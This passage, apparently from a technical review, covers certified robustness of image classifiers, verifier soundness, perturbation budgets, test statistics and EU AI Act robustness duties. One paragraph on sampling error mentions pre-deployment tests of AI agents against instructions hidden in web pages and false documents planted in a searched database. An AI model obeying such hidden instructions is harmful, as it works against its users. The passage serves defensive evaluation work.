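5. If p_A exceeds 0.5, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise, abstain.

The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and it applies to g, not to the base network. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Ordinary predictions need far fewer copies, but an attacker can make the prediction procedure abstain by pushing the top class's probability close to one half.

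On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of images at an l2 radius of 0.5 and 12 percent at a radius of 3. The second result needed four times as much noise, which lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 67 to 44 percent.

### Converting the radius to other norms

An l2 certificate also covers some perturbations under other norms. If none of an input's d values changes by more than r, the perturbation's l2 norm is at most r√d, so a certified l2 radius of R guarantees an l-infinity radius of R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so this radius is about R/55.4. A perturbation's l2 norm never exceeds its l1 norm, so the certificate also guarantees an l1 radius of R.

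| Norm | Guaranteed by R = 0.64 | Customary budget | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 0.64 | 0.5 | all |
| l-infinity | 2.9/255 | 8/255 | 37% |
| l1 | 0.64 | 12 | 5% |

Covering the l-infinity budget would take an l2 radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.5, the classifier would have to assign the same class to at least 99.97 percent of the noisy copies to reach that radius. The l1 budget allows twelve values to change from 0 to 1, a change with an l2 length of 3.46. A radius that large cannot be certified at this noise level, because even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the radius is only about 1.9.

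Other forms of smoothing have not removed the problem. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) computes l-infinity radii differently, but the radii are still small, which it attributes to theoretical limits. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that its l2 certificate at 0.05 does not cover an l-infinity budget of 0.05.

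### Bound propagation

Bound propagation analyses the network itself. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, starts with the range each input value can take and computes, layer by layer, the range each unit can reach. It certifies the image if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

These ranges are safe but often too wide. Suppose an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two hidden units h₁ and h₂ both equal x, and the correct class leads by 0.1 + h₁ − h₂. The lead is always 0.1 because the two units cancel. Interval arithmetic treats the units as independent, so it allows h₁ = 0.4 and h₂ = 0.6 at once. This gives a lower limit of −0.1 on the lead, and the proof fails because the limit is negative.

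Linear bound propagation solves this by writing each bound as a linear function of the input, so that x cancels out. It also handles several norms in the same way. If a bound has coefficient vector a, an l_p perturbation of size ε can lower it by at most ε‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Another remedy is to split the problem. Cutting the range of x into four equal parts raises the lower limit in each to 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, which is enough for a proof. Branch and bound repeats such splits, either on the inputs or on whether a unit is active, until every part has a proof or one contains a counterexample. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines linear bounds with branch and bound.

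### What l1 and l-infinity guarantees imply together

Smoothing gives l2 guarantees that convert poorly to l1 and l-infinity. Going the other way works better. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, showed that guarantees of size ε₁ in l1 and ε∞ in l-infinity together imply one for every norm between them. For a classifier that is affine (linear plus a constant) throughout the region, the guaranteed radius is

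r_p = ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q),

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞ and again 1/p + 1/q = 1. At the customary budgets, ε₁/ε∞ is 382.5 and α is 0.5, so the l2 radius is 12/√382.25 = 0.61. This covers the whole customary l2 budget of 0.5.

As Tramèr and Boneh noted for linear classifiers, mixing the two perturbation types gives an attacker no advantage here, so the guarantee extends to the convex hull of the l1 and l-infinity sets. Without that property, only the two sets themselves are safe, and the radius is

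r_p = (ε∞^p + (ε₁ − ε∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1))^(1/p),

which gives only 0.218 in l2. This is barely better than the 0.217 from converting the l1 guarantee alone.

A network with ReLU units, which output max(0, z), is piecewise affine. Croce and Hein therefore measure the distance from an image to the edge of its affine piece as well as to the decision boundary. They take the smaller of the two distances as ε₁ in the l1 norm and as ε∞ in the l-infinity norm. Their training method, MMR-Universal, pushes both kinds of boundary away from the training images. If a network has l1 and l-infinity certificates from another method, the evaluator can normally claim only the l2 radius of 0.218 and needs a separate l2 proof to reach 0.5.

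### Certified training for several norms

In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) introduced CURE, a family of methods for training networks to be certifiable under several norms. They measured union certified accuracy, the share of images for which computed bounds prove that the network predicts the correct class under every l1, l2 and l-infinity perturbation within set size limits.

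All versions of CURE train on l2 and l-infinity. They compute a loss for each norm by finding an adversarial example and propagating a small box of inputs around it through the network. CURE-Joint adds the two losses, CURE-Max uses the larger, and CURE-Random applies each norm to half of the batch. CURE-Scratch builds on CURE-Max by adding a penalty when the bounds for the two norms differ on already certified images. Like RAMP, it also blends in useful parts of ordinary training updates. CURE-Finetune uses the same penalty to fine-tune a network already trained for l-infinity.

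The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for l∞, l2 and l1 budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 1, respectively. The l1 budget is a twelfth of the usual one.

| Training | No attack | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| l2 | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| CURE-Max | 51.5% | 33.9% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 16.8% |
| CURE-Random | 53.0% | 28.9% | 28.0% | 34.6% | 24.0% |
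| CURE-Scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

The 25.8 percent in the paper's abstract for CIFAR-10 is a gain in percentage points, from 3.5 to 29.3 percent. On MNIST, the best union accuracy rose from 38.5 to 70.5 percent.

The benefit of training for several norms depends on the budgets. With budgets of 2/255, 0.25 and 0.5 on CIFAR-10, training for l-infinity alone already gives 60.3 percent union accuracy, and CURE-Scratch gives 61.2 percent, a difference of nine images. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs, CURE-Random scored 23.5 percent and CURE-Scratch 22.4 percent, a difference of about two of the 170 images tested.

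Jiang and colleagues also tested attacks that replace a 2-by-2 patch of pixels. None of the networks had trained on these attacks. The patch contains twelve colour values, so the l1 size of the change can reach 12, far above the budget used here. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was zero for networks trained for either norm alone, 10.1 percent with CURE-Scratch and 16.0 percent with CURE-Random.

### Certified and attack-based accuracy compared

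The table sets certified accuracies from the CURE experiments beside the best attack-based results on CIFAR-10 given earlier.

| Budget | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 36.3% | 73.71% |
| l2, 0.5 | 56.5% | 84.97% |
| Union of 8/255, 0.5 and an l1 budget | 29.3% (l1 budget 1) | 53.3% (l1 budget 12) |

The union budgets differ, but the attacks used the larger l1 budget. At CURE's budgets, the attack-based accuracy should be at least as high as the reported one, so the gap is at least 24 points.

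Most of the gap comes from differences between the networks rather than from loose proofs. CURE-Finetune classifies only 40.2 percent of unaltered images correctly, so better proofs could raise its certified union accuracy of 29.3 percent by at most 10.9 points. For the competition's CNN-7 under l-infinity, they could add at most 1.34 points. The networks tested with attacks are much larger and trained on extra data. Those that verifiers can handle are small, and training them to make proofs possible greatly lowers their accuracy on unaltered images.

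Smoothing can leave a wider gap on a single classifier. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, accuracy under attack exceeded certified accuracy by 16 to 32 points. Those were transfer attacks, and stronger attacks might have narrowed the gap.

### False proofs from faulty verifiers

A certificate is also only as reliable as the program that computes it. A bug in a verifier can go unnoticed if no attack finds a counterexample to a reported proof. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore built 26 small networks with known counterexamples. They trained each network to misclassify ten planted points by a narrow margin, and used adversarial training to make it resist attack everywhere else. They kept a planted point only if AutoAttack and PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, found no counterexample around the same input. They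 kept 206 of the 260 points.

Any claimed proof for one of these 206 cases is false. Three established verifiers made such claims:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT "proved" all ten cases on two networks with average pooling, when splitting on unit activations. Both relied on the same library, which wrongly assumed that the pooling window always moves by its own width. Its developers have fixed the error.
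- The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 of 30 cases on three other networks. Its developers suspect the connection to an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak confirmation if they share code.

The benchmark was added to the verification competition in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted one wrong result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT. They name a longer-term goal of requiring verifiers to output proofs that separate programs could check.

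### Certificates for geometric changes

Rotations and similar changes need a different starting point, because they move pixels far outside any small norm budget. As the angle changes, each pixel's value follows a curve. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, present Super-DeepG, which encloses these curves between straight lines:

1. Divide the range of angles into short intervals, such as one degree each.
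2. Rotate the image by a few sample angles in each interval, and fit a line below and a line above each pixel's values.
3. Compute how fast the values can change between samples, and move the lines outwards far enough to cover every angle.
4. Pass the lines to a linear bound propagation program.

Super-DeepG's predecessor, DeepG, uses the same idea but solves many small optimisation problems in turn. Super-DeepG replaces them with formulas that a graphics processor evaluates in parallel, which makes it up to 526 times faster. The network classified 74 of 100 unrotated CIFAR-10 images correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 65 of the 100 for rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction. It took 7.58 seconds per image, compared with 2,389.70 for DeepG. On TinyImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18 percent of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees.

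In CURE's geometric tests on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy averaged over three combinations of small geometric and lighting changes was 28.1 percent for the l-infinity-trained network, 32.9 percent for CURE-Scratch and 34.9 percent for CURE-Joint. Jiang and colleagues computed these figures with FGV, a fast method based on intervals. On the network where Super-DeepG certified 65 percent of images, FGV certified at most 23 percent. CURE's figures may therefore be too low, and part of the difference between its versions may reflect how well FGV works on each one.

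Changes in camera position are harder still to certify. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) certifies networks against the perspective changes that camera movement causes. For tilts of up to 5 degrees up or down, it certifies 5 percent of cases on MNIST, 10 percent on CIFAR-10 and none on a set of traffic signs. The paper concludes that the networks can be highly vulnerable to such changes, but low certified accuracy is not enough to show this, because the bounds also include images that no camera movement would produce. An attack that searches over real camera positions would show how many of the uncertified cases are failures.

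## Choosing perturbation budgets and pass or fail thresholds

To decide from a robustness score whether to deploy a model, a developer must choose which alterations count, how large they may be, and how often the model may fail. Which alterations count depends on what an attacker can do to the input. The size limit depends on what people would notice or what the attacker can physically manage. The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm an error would do.

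Changing the perturbation budget or the threshold can reverse a pass or fail decision. Networks trained with Jiang and Singh's RAMP method reached 59.1 percent union accuracy with an l-infinity budget of 2/255 and 44.6 percent with 8/255, so they would meet a 50 percent threshold at the smaller budget but not at the larger one. Some attacks have no obvious budget. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) mentions fake eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects, and argues that any single, simply defined perturbation type is probably insufficient. If an evaluator leaves such attacks out, the test report should list them as untested.

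### Where the customary budgets came from

The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is a convention. Mądry and colleagues wanted the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity and took the l-infinity limit from earlier work as a natural choice. They set the limit to 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, but their paper's main text does not derive that number. The value still varied a year later, when *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) trained CIFAR-10 networks at 4/255 under l-infinity and 0.314 under l2.

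RobustBench then made 8/255 and 0.5 the standard. Croce and colleagues say they use limits from the literature that are meant to leave every image's true label unchanged. These shared limits make networks comparable, but they don't show what an attacker on a particular system can do. Researchers in other fields sometimes choose different budgets. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 and repeats its main comparison at 8/255. The robust models trained at the larger budget were slightly less accurate, but the conclusions stayed the same.

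The MNIST budget of 0.3 may partly reflect the limits of adversarial training. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) retrained the MNIST network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 and found that adversarial training failed above 0.3, where the distortion is plainly visible.

A network can also fail just beyond the budget it was trained on. Mądry and colleagues saw the accuracy of their MNIST network drop sharply soon after the budget passed 0.3. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) calls this a "robustness cliff" and tries to avoid it by raising the budget during training until the attack succeeds or the budget reaches a maximum. Because a real attacker isn't bound by the evaluator's chosen limit, an evaluator can look for a cliff by testing somewhat above it, for example at 10/255 as well as 8/255.

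For data other than images, a norm limit often has no clear meaning. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) limits each feature of a network traffic record, such as the packet rate, to values already observed for a given class. These limits keep the altered record plausible, but an attacker may be able to produce behaviour that the data set does not contain.

### What people can still recognise

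In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested whether people still recognise images altered within a norm limit. Each of 399 people chose labels for 25 images. Some saw unaltered images, some saw images altered to fool a network, and others saw images altered by a similar amount to fool people as well. The table gives the share of correct labels.

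| Images and limit | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 to 5 percent of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The most striking result is on MNIST, where a member of the team edited the digits by hand and turned most of them into other digits by changing about 35 of 784 pixels. The CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence about the customary budgets, because an l2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual limit and an l∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower limits.

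Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested how well people classify images altered within the 8/255 budget. Their network leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 l-infinity ranking with 73.71 percent robust accuracy, so it misclassified 2,629 test images after AutoAttack altered them. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled those altered images, and the people were right on about 64 percent. If they were also right on the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.46 percent.

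Bartoldson and colleagues called an altered image valid if at least two of the four labellers were correct, or if one was correct with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39 percent of the invalid images, most labellers made the same wrong choice as the network because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. The rest were too ambiguous to identify.

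A threshold of 95 percent at 8/255 would therefore fail a model that classifies images about as well as people do. The exact ceiling is uncertain. The study had only three human labellers, all from the research team. Roughly two thirds of their shortfall came from the attack, and the rest came from images they also misread unaltered. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so people might do worse against alterations designed to fool them. However, Bartoldson and colleagues separately estimated a similar limit by fitting curves to the results of many training runs. The curves levelled off near 90 percent even with unlimited data and computation.

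They propose leaving invalid images out of the test, which raises their network's score to 79.49 percent and the human estimate to 96.46 percent. This correction favours the network, because the labellers examined only images that it had got wrong, so every image they removed had counted as a failure. It would be fairer if labellers also examined altered images that the network got right, but this would require new labels for every network, since each attack produces different images. A developer who cannot collect those labels can choose a smaller budget at which people rarely make mistakes.

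### Budgets of comparable severity

A union score is hard to interpret if one norm's budget is much harsher than the others. For ImageNet and its 100-class subset, researchers have combined the same l-infinity budget of 4/255 with l1 budgets of 40, 75 and 255. Scionis and colleagues use an l1 budget of 40 and an l2 budget of 3, while Jiang and Singh use 255 and 2. Jiang and Singh's l1 attacker can therefore make more than six times as much total change to an image.

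Equal l2 length is a poor way to match budgets across norms. A change of 0.1 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 length of 5.5, slightly less than the 6 that Sharif and colleagues used in their l2 study. Yet people's accuracy fell by 55 points on the l-infinity images and by 36 on the l2 images. Part of the difference may come from how the team made the images.

Distances between classes set a firm upper limit on the budget. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows an MNIST 7 and a 9 that are only 3.21 apart in l2. With an l2 budget of 1.6 or more, an attacker can reach the image halfway between them from either digit, so no classifier can be right on both. Under l-infinity, the same two digits are 0.996 apart, so no image is within reach of both until the budget is about 0.5. The MNIST budget of 0.3 is below that limit, but the l2 budget of 2 that Tramèr and Boneh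 used is too large for this pair. A few such pairs barely affect a score, but they show that the l2 budget is the harsher of the two in this respect.

Kang and colleagues matched attacks by the accuracy of specialist networks, and by that measure the customary CIFAR-10 budgets are fairly similar in strength. The 18-layer specialists described earlier kept about 48 percent accuracy under l-infinity, 53 percent under l1 and 62 percent under l2, so the l2 budget is the most lenient. Matching by human error would better serve the purpose of a budget. The evaluator would have people label images altered under each norm, then choose the perturbation sizes that reduce people's accuracy by the same small amount, such as two percentage points.

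Budgets do not need to match if they describe a particular attacker. For example, someone who can put a sticker on a sign but cannot alter the camera's output has a large budget for a small area of the image and none for the rest.

### Sampling error

A score on a finite set of images is an estimate. If a model classifies a share p of n randomly chosen images correctly under attack, an approximate one-sided 95 percent lower bound on its accuracy is

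p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 52 percent on 1,000 images, the square root is 0.0158 and the lower bound is 49.4 percent, so the model has not cleared a 50 percent threshold. It would need about 52.6 percent on the same number of images. A score of 52 percent would be just enough with about 1,700 images, and with 10,000 images its lower bound would be 51.2 percent.

This formula does not work for very rare failures. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives n ≈ 3/f, so showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a perfect result on it would show only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Aircraft certification conventionally limits catastrophic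 system failures to about one per billion flight hours, and showing that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure.

Looser requirements need far fewer trials. *Auto-ART* requires two attacks on AI agents to each succeed less than 5 percent of the time before deployment. One attack hides instructions in web pages, and the other plants false documents in a database the agent searches. Fifty-nine failed attacks in a row are enough to show a success rate below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence.

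Repeated testing weakens these guarantees. A model exactly at the threshold has a 5 percent chance of passing one test, but if its developer tests it on new images every month and keeps the best result, it has a 46 percent chance of passing at least once in a year. Choosing the best of many candidate models has a similar effect. The final decision should therefore use images that were not used to choose the model, and a failed model should be retested only after a change that could plausibly have fixed it.

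### A weak attack and a narrow interval

A confidence interval shows how much the score might change with different images, but not how much it might change with a better attack. Mądry and colleagues measured 50.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of PGD and 45.8 percent with 20 steps. With 10,000 test images, the sampling margin is 0.8 points, about a fifth of the difference between the two results. Adding images to the seven-step test would have narrowed the interval, but the measured accuracy would still have been too high.

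An interval wholly below the threshold is enough to fail a model, but one wholly above it supports a pass only against the attacks tested. If the score is the share of inputs certified as robust and the verifier is correct, the pass covers every attack within the stated budget.

Random trials are even weaker evidence about an attacker who searches for errors. *ironing out the squiggles* describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which a network learned to separate points on two concentric spheres. The network made no errors on 10 million random points, which puts its failure rate below about 3 in 10 million. Even so, the shape of its decision boundary implied that it assigned some points on one sphere to the other.

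The linear score described earlier shows how this can happen. The worst perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image changes that score 55 times as much as typical random noise does. Suppose the budget is 8/255 and the correct class leads by ten times the typical random change. The chance that random noise causes an error is then less than 1 in 10²¹, but an attacker who moves every value in the harmful direction needs only 18 percent of the budget, or about 1.4/255. A single gradient step would therefore reveal a problem that no feasible number of random trials would find.

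### Rules for passing a model

The table shows four CIFAR-10 networks that Scionis and colleagues attacked at the customary budgets, with 1,000 images and 12,000 queries per image.

| Trained against | l1 | l2 | l-infinity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 10.4% | 70.3% | 67.8% | 49.5% |
| l2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% | 54.9% |
| l1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% | 49.9% |
| All three | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% | 45.1% |

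The simplest rule is to require an absolute minimum robust accuracy under one norm. A 60 percent requirement under l-infinity would pass the first network, even though that network fails on almost nine in ten images under l1.

Requiring a minimum score under every norm prevents this. With a threshold of 40 percent, only the l2-trained network passes, with lower bounds of about 41 percent under l1 and l-infinity. The network trained against all three norms fails because of its l-infinity score. The evaluator does not have to widen the intervals to account for running three tests, because a model that is too weak under some norm can pass overall only by passing the test for that norm, which it does at most 5 percent of the time.

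A minimum on union accuracy is stricter and fits an attacker who can choose the norm for each image. The l2-trained network's union accuracy is at most 43.6 percent. It would drop below 40 percent if other attacks fooled the network on 37 of the images that survived the l1 attack.

A limit on how far accuracy may drop under attack can favor poor models. The RobustBench leader loses 20 points under attack, while the small certified network described earlier loses only 12 because it starts from a much lower accuracy. A maximum drop of 15 points would pass the small network and fail the leader, so the rule makes sense only alongside an absolute minimum accuracy.

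A developer who updates a model regularly may require the new version to be no worse than the old one. Testing both on the same images makes this comparison much more precise. Suppose the old model is right on 520 of 1,000 images under attack and the new one on 510, with 40 images lost and 30 gained. The measured loss is 1 point, and the one-sided 95 percent bound on the true loss is 2.4 points. If the models had been tested on separate sets of images, the bound would be 4.7 points. The rule still allows a slow decline, because ten updates could each lose one point. Also comparing each version with a fixed reference model would reveal this decline.

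For a model that faces deliberate attacks, the best main rule is a union minimum, with the comparison against earlier versions as an additional condition. The scores for separate norms then help explain a failure.

### Auto-ART's security score

*Auto-ART* also combines its results into one security score,

S = 0.4 × accuracy + 0.4 × (1 − average attack success rate) + 0.2 × certified share.

Suppose a model has 93 percent accuracy on unaltered images and no certificates. Attacks succeed on 100 percent of images under l1, 20 percent under l2 and 25 percent under l-infinity, an average of 48.3 percent. The model scores 0.58 (0.372 for accuracy, 0.207 for resistance to attacks and 0 for certificates), so it would pass a threshold of 0.5 despite having no resistance to l1 attacks. Adding a semantic and a spatial attack with success rates of 20 and 25 percent would raise the score to 0.62, because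 the l1 failure would count for a fifth of the average instead of a third.

The score can also rank a useless model above an accurate one. The classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same answer has 10 percent accuracy. If the attack success rate counts only images that were classified correctly before the attack, and the certified share is 10 percent, this classifier scores 0.04 + 0.4 + 0.02 = 0.46. An undefended network with 95 percent accuracy that fails under every attack scores 0.38. Neither model should be used where attacks are likely.

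The separate threshold of 40 percent robust accuracy in *Auto-ART*'s sample configuration is clearer, but whether a network passes still depends on the attacks. To show the value of testing several norms, *Auto-ART* describes a network that has 70.69 percent accuracy under l-infinity and loses 23.5 points under l1. With about 47 percent left, the network would pass under both norms. It would probably fail under stronger l1 attacks. None of the 12 l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 networks that Scionis and colleagues tested kept more than 15.4 percent accuracy at an l1 budget of 12.

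### Consequences and the attacker's costs

A threshold such as 40 or 50 percent may be useful for comparing research models, but it isn't based on the harm an error causes. For the ballot scanners studied by Mahmood and colleagues, the threshold can be based on the smallest lead the election office wants to protect. In their example, an attack that works one time in ten shifts a race by 2.5 points. If the shift is proportional to the success rate, protecting a two-point lead requires keeping the attack's success rate below 8 percent, and protecting a half-point lead requires keeping it below 2 percent.

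The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. An attack that works 5 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. A threshold of 5 percent is therefore reasonable only if the system limits attempts or detects failed ones.

When each attempt costs the attacker money, the threshold can be based on that cost and the value of a success. If an attempt costs $1 and a success is worth $1,000, attacking is profitable when more than 0.1 percent of attempts succeed. No current image classifier comes close to 99.9 percent robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budgets, so the developer would have to make attempts more expensive, for example with identity checks, or reduce the gain by having a person review valuable decisions.

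A white-box attacker can avoid most of the consequences of failed submissions by testing images privately and submitting only one that works. If the attacker can also choose which image to alter, even high robust accuracy gives little protection. At 99 percent robust accuracy, a random set of 100 images has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one vulnerable image. Robust accuracy is more informative when the attacker has to use a particular image, such as their own identity photograph.

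Human attention can also limit the attacker. Sharif and colleagues give the example of a person in disguise at an airport, whom staff can stop if they notice the disguise. A budget based on what people notice makes sense there. If nobody looks at the input before the system acts on it, the attacker has no reason to keep the alteration subtle, and the budget should reflect what the attacker can physically or technically change.

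### When a pass expires

A pass applies only to the version of the model that was tested and the attacks known at the time. The model should be tested again when its weights or preprocessing change, when the attacker's access changes, or when a stronger attack appears. On CIFAR-10, for example, the MeanSparse network would have passed a 75 percent threshold under AutoAttack but failed it under an attack adapted to its design.

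*Auto-ART* summarises work by Dai and colleagues on continual adaptive robustness, the idea that a defence should adapt to new types of attack as they appear. Their training method adds a penalty based on the network's class scores, which helps the network stay robust to earlier attacks while it learns to resist new ones. They tested it on more than 100 combinations of attacks. According to *Auto-ART*, the method gives no guarantee against types of attack not used in training.

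Even a model that can adapt is exposed from the time a new attack appears until the next update. The developer needs a plan for that period, such as human review or a return to a simpler system. After the update, the evaluator should rerun the old attacks along with the new one, because training against a new attack can weaken resistance to earlier ones. Replaying saved adversarial examples is a quick first check, but the evaluator also has to generate new ones against the updated model, since the old images were made for the previous weights.

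A retest can sometimes stop early. Scionis and colleagues compared an established network, tested with 12,000 queries per image, with a candidate tested with 4,000. The candidate's robustness curve was already lower at every perturbation size, and more queries could only lower it further, so they could reject the candidate after a third of the full computation.

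## What standards and law require of a threshold

A developer who has chosen a budget and a threshold may also have to justify them to a regulator. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and to resist adversarial examples, but it sets no numerical standard for either. High-risk systems include those used in biometrics, employment and education, and some that form part of regulated products.

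### Article 15 of the AI Act

The duties are in Article 15, whose full text is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Three of its paragraphs affect thresholds:

- Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life.
- Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Backup or fail-safe plans may help achieve this.
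- Paragraph 5 requires resilience against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for adversarial examples.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, contrast the first two standards, "appropriate level" and "as resilient as possible". An appropriate level depends on the risk, so a provider can stop once the remaining risk is acceptable. "As resilient as possible", read literally, has no such stopping point. For adversarial examples, paragraph 5 requires solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so setting the threshold takes a judgement about risk.

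The Act therefore treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity matter and accidental disturbances as a robustness matter. Semantic changes can fall under both. An image may be tilted because the camera was badly mounted or because an attacker tilted it, and only the attack calls for a worst-case score. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other performance metrics but doesn't mention cybersecurity, so an official benchmark for adversarial attacks may never appear.

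The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products, according to both *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, and the annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

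### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards organisation writes at the European Commission's request. Providers don't have to use it. But once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard, a system that complies with it is legally presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission explains that public authorities must then prove that the system doesn't meet them if they dispute it.

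The details of a standard therefore matter. If a harmonised standard let providers test against any attack they chose, an authority that suspected a provider of choosing an easy one would have to show that the system was insecure.

Nolte and colleagues point out that, under Article 42(2), certificates from the EU's Cybersecurity Act can also count towards Article 15. Regulation 2026/1744 confirms that conformity with the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, can count too, but only for requirements that the manufacturer's declaration covers. A declaration covering only passwords and software updates would presumably not satisfy the duty on adversarial examples.

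### The European drafts

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, to support paragraph 5. It entered public enquiry on 7 May 2026, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet, still listed it as under development in July 2026. After publication, the Commission has to review the standard before it can be listed in the Official Journal.

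The free sample of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* contains the introduction, the scope and some of the definitions. According to the scope, the standard provides objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. Under the introduction, providers may replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another if they justify the change in the technical documentation. The introduction also states that the measures do not guarantee protection against every attack.

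The clauses that matter most for thresholds appear in the sample only as headings. Clause 11.5 covers adversarial testing, with subclauses on identifying relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Clause 11.9, on acceptance criteria, begins on the same page as clause 12, so it takes up less than a page. That leaves little room for separate thresholds for face recognition, medical imaging and other uses. The draft probably describes how to set criteria and leaves providers to choose the numbers.

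The robustness standard is much further behind, and its number has changed. Older documents list it as prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness". The catalogue entry in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, still has that title, but its abstract describes a transparency standard, and the Luxembourg data sheet lists Part 2 as "Transparency". Accuracy is now Part 4 and robustness is Part 5, and DIN gives both projects a start date of 4 August 2026. DIN's entry for Part 5 includes no text or abstract.

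DIN gives September 2025 as the start date for Part 2 and January 2027 as the date of its draft, 16 months later. At the same pace, a draft of the robustness part would appear in December 2027, the month the first high-risk duties begin. Until then, providers can use non-binding guides such as the one from AESIA, Spain's AI agency, which still lists prEN 18229-2 as the forthcoming reference on accuracy and robustness.

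### How draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 treats thresholds

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a more detailed public text in their 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. It is the draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, and is available in full from ISO (2025). ISO says voting has closed, but the text is still a draft. Following it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, although European standards bodies prefer to build on international standards where these fit the law.

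The draft spreads the work over the life of the system:

1. At the start, the developer describes the conditions of use and the perturbations the network should withstand, including their variability and intensity, and justifies these choices.
2. The developer sets a threshold before the assessment. It has to reflect the task, the domain, the specific use and existing good practice.
3. The evaluator tests each perturbation separately where possible, and then tests meaningful combinations.
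4. The developer checks the thresholds again after a change in hardware or numerical precision, and at intervals during operation. Riskier systems need more frequent checks.

Setting the threshold first stops a developer from lowering it after a bad result, but the draft also allows a developer who sets no threshold at the start to set one during development, based on the network's baseline performance. A developer who has already measured 44 percent robust accuracy could then choose a threshold of 40 percent, with the written justification as the only safeguard.

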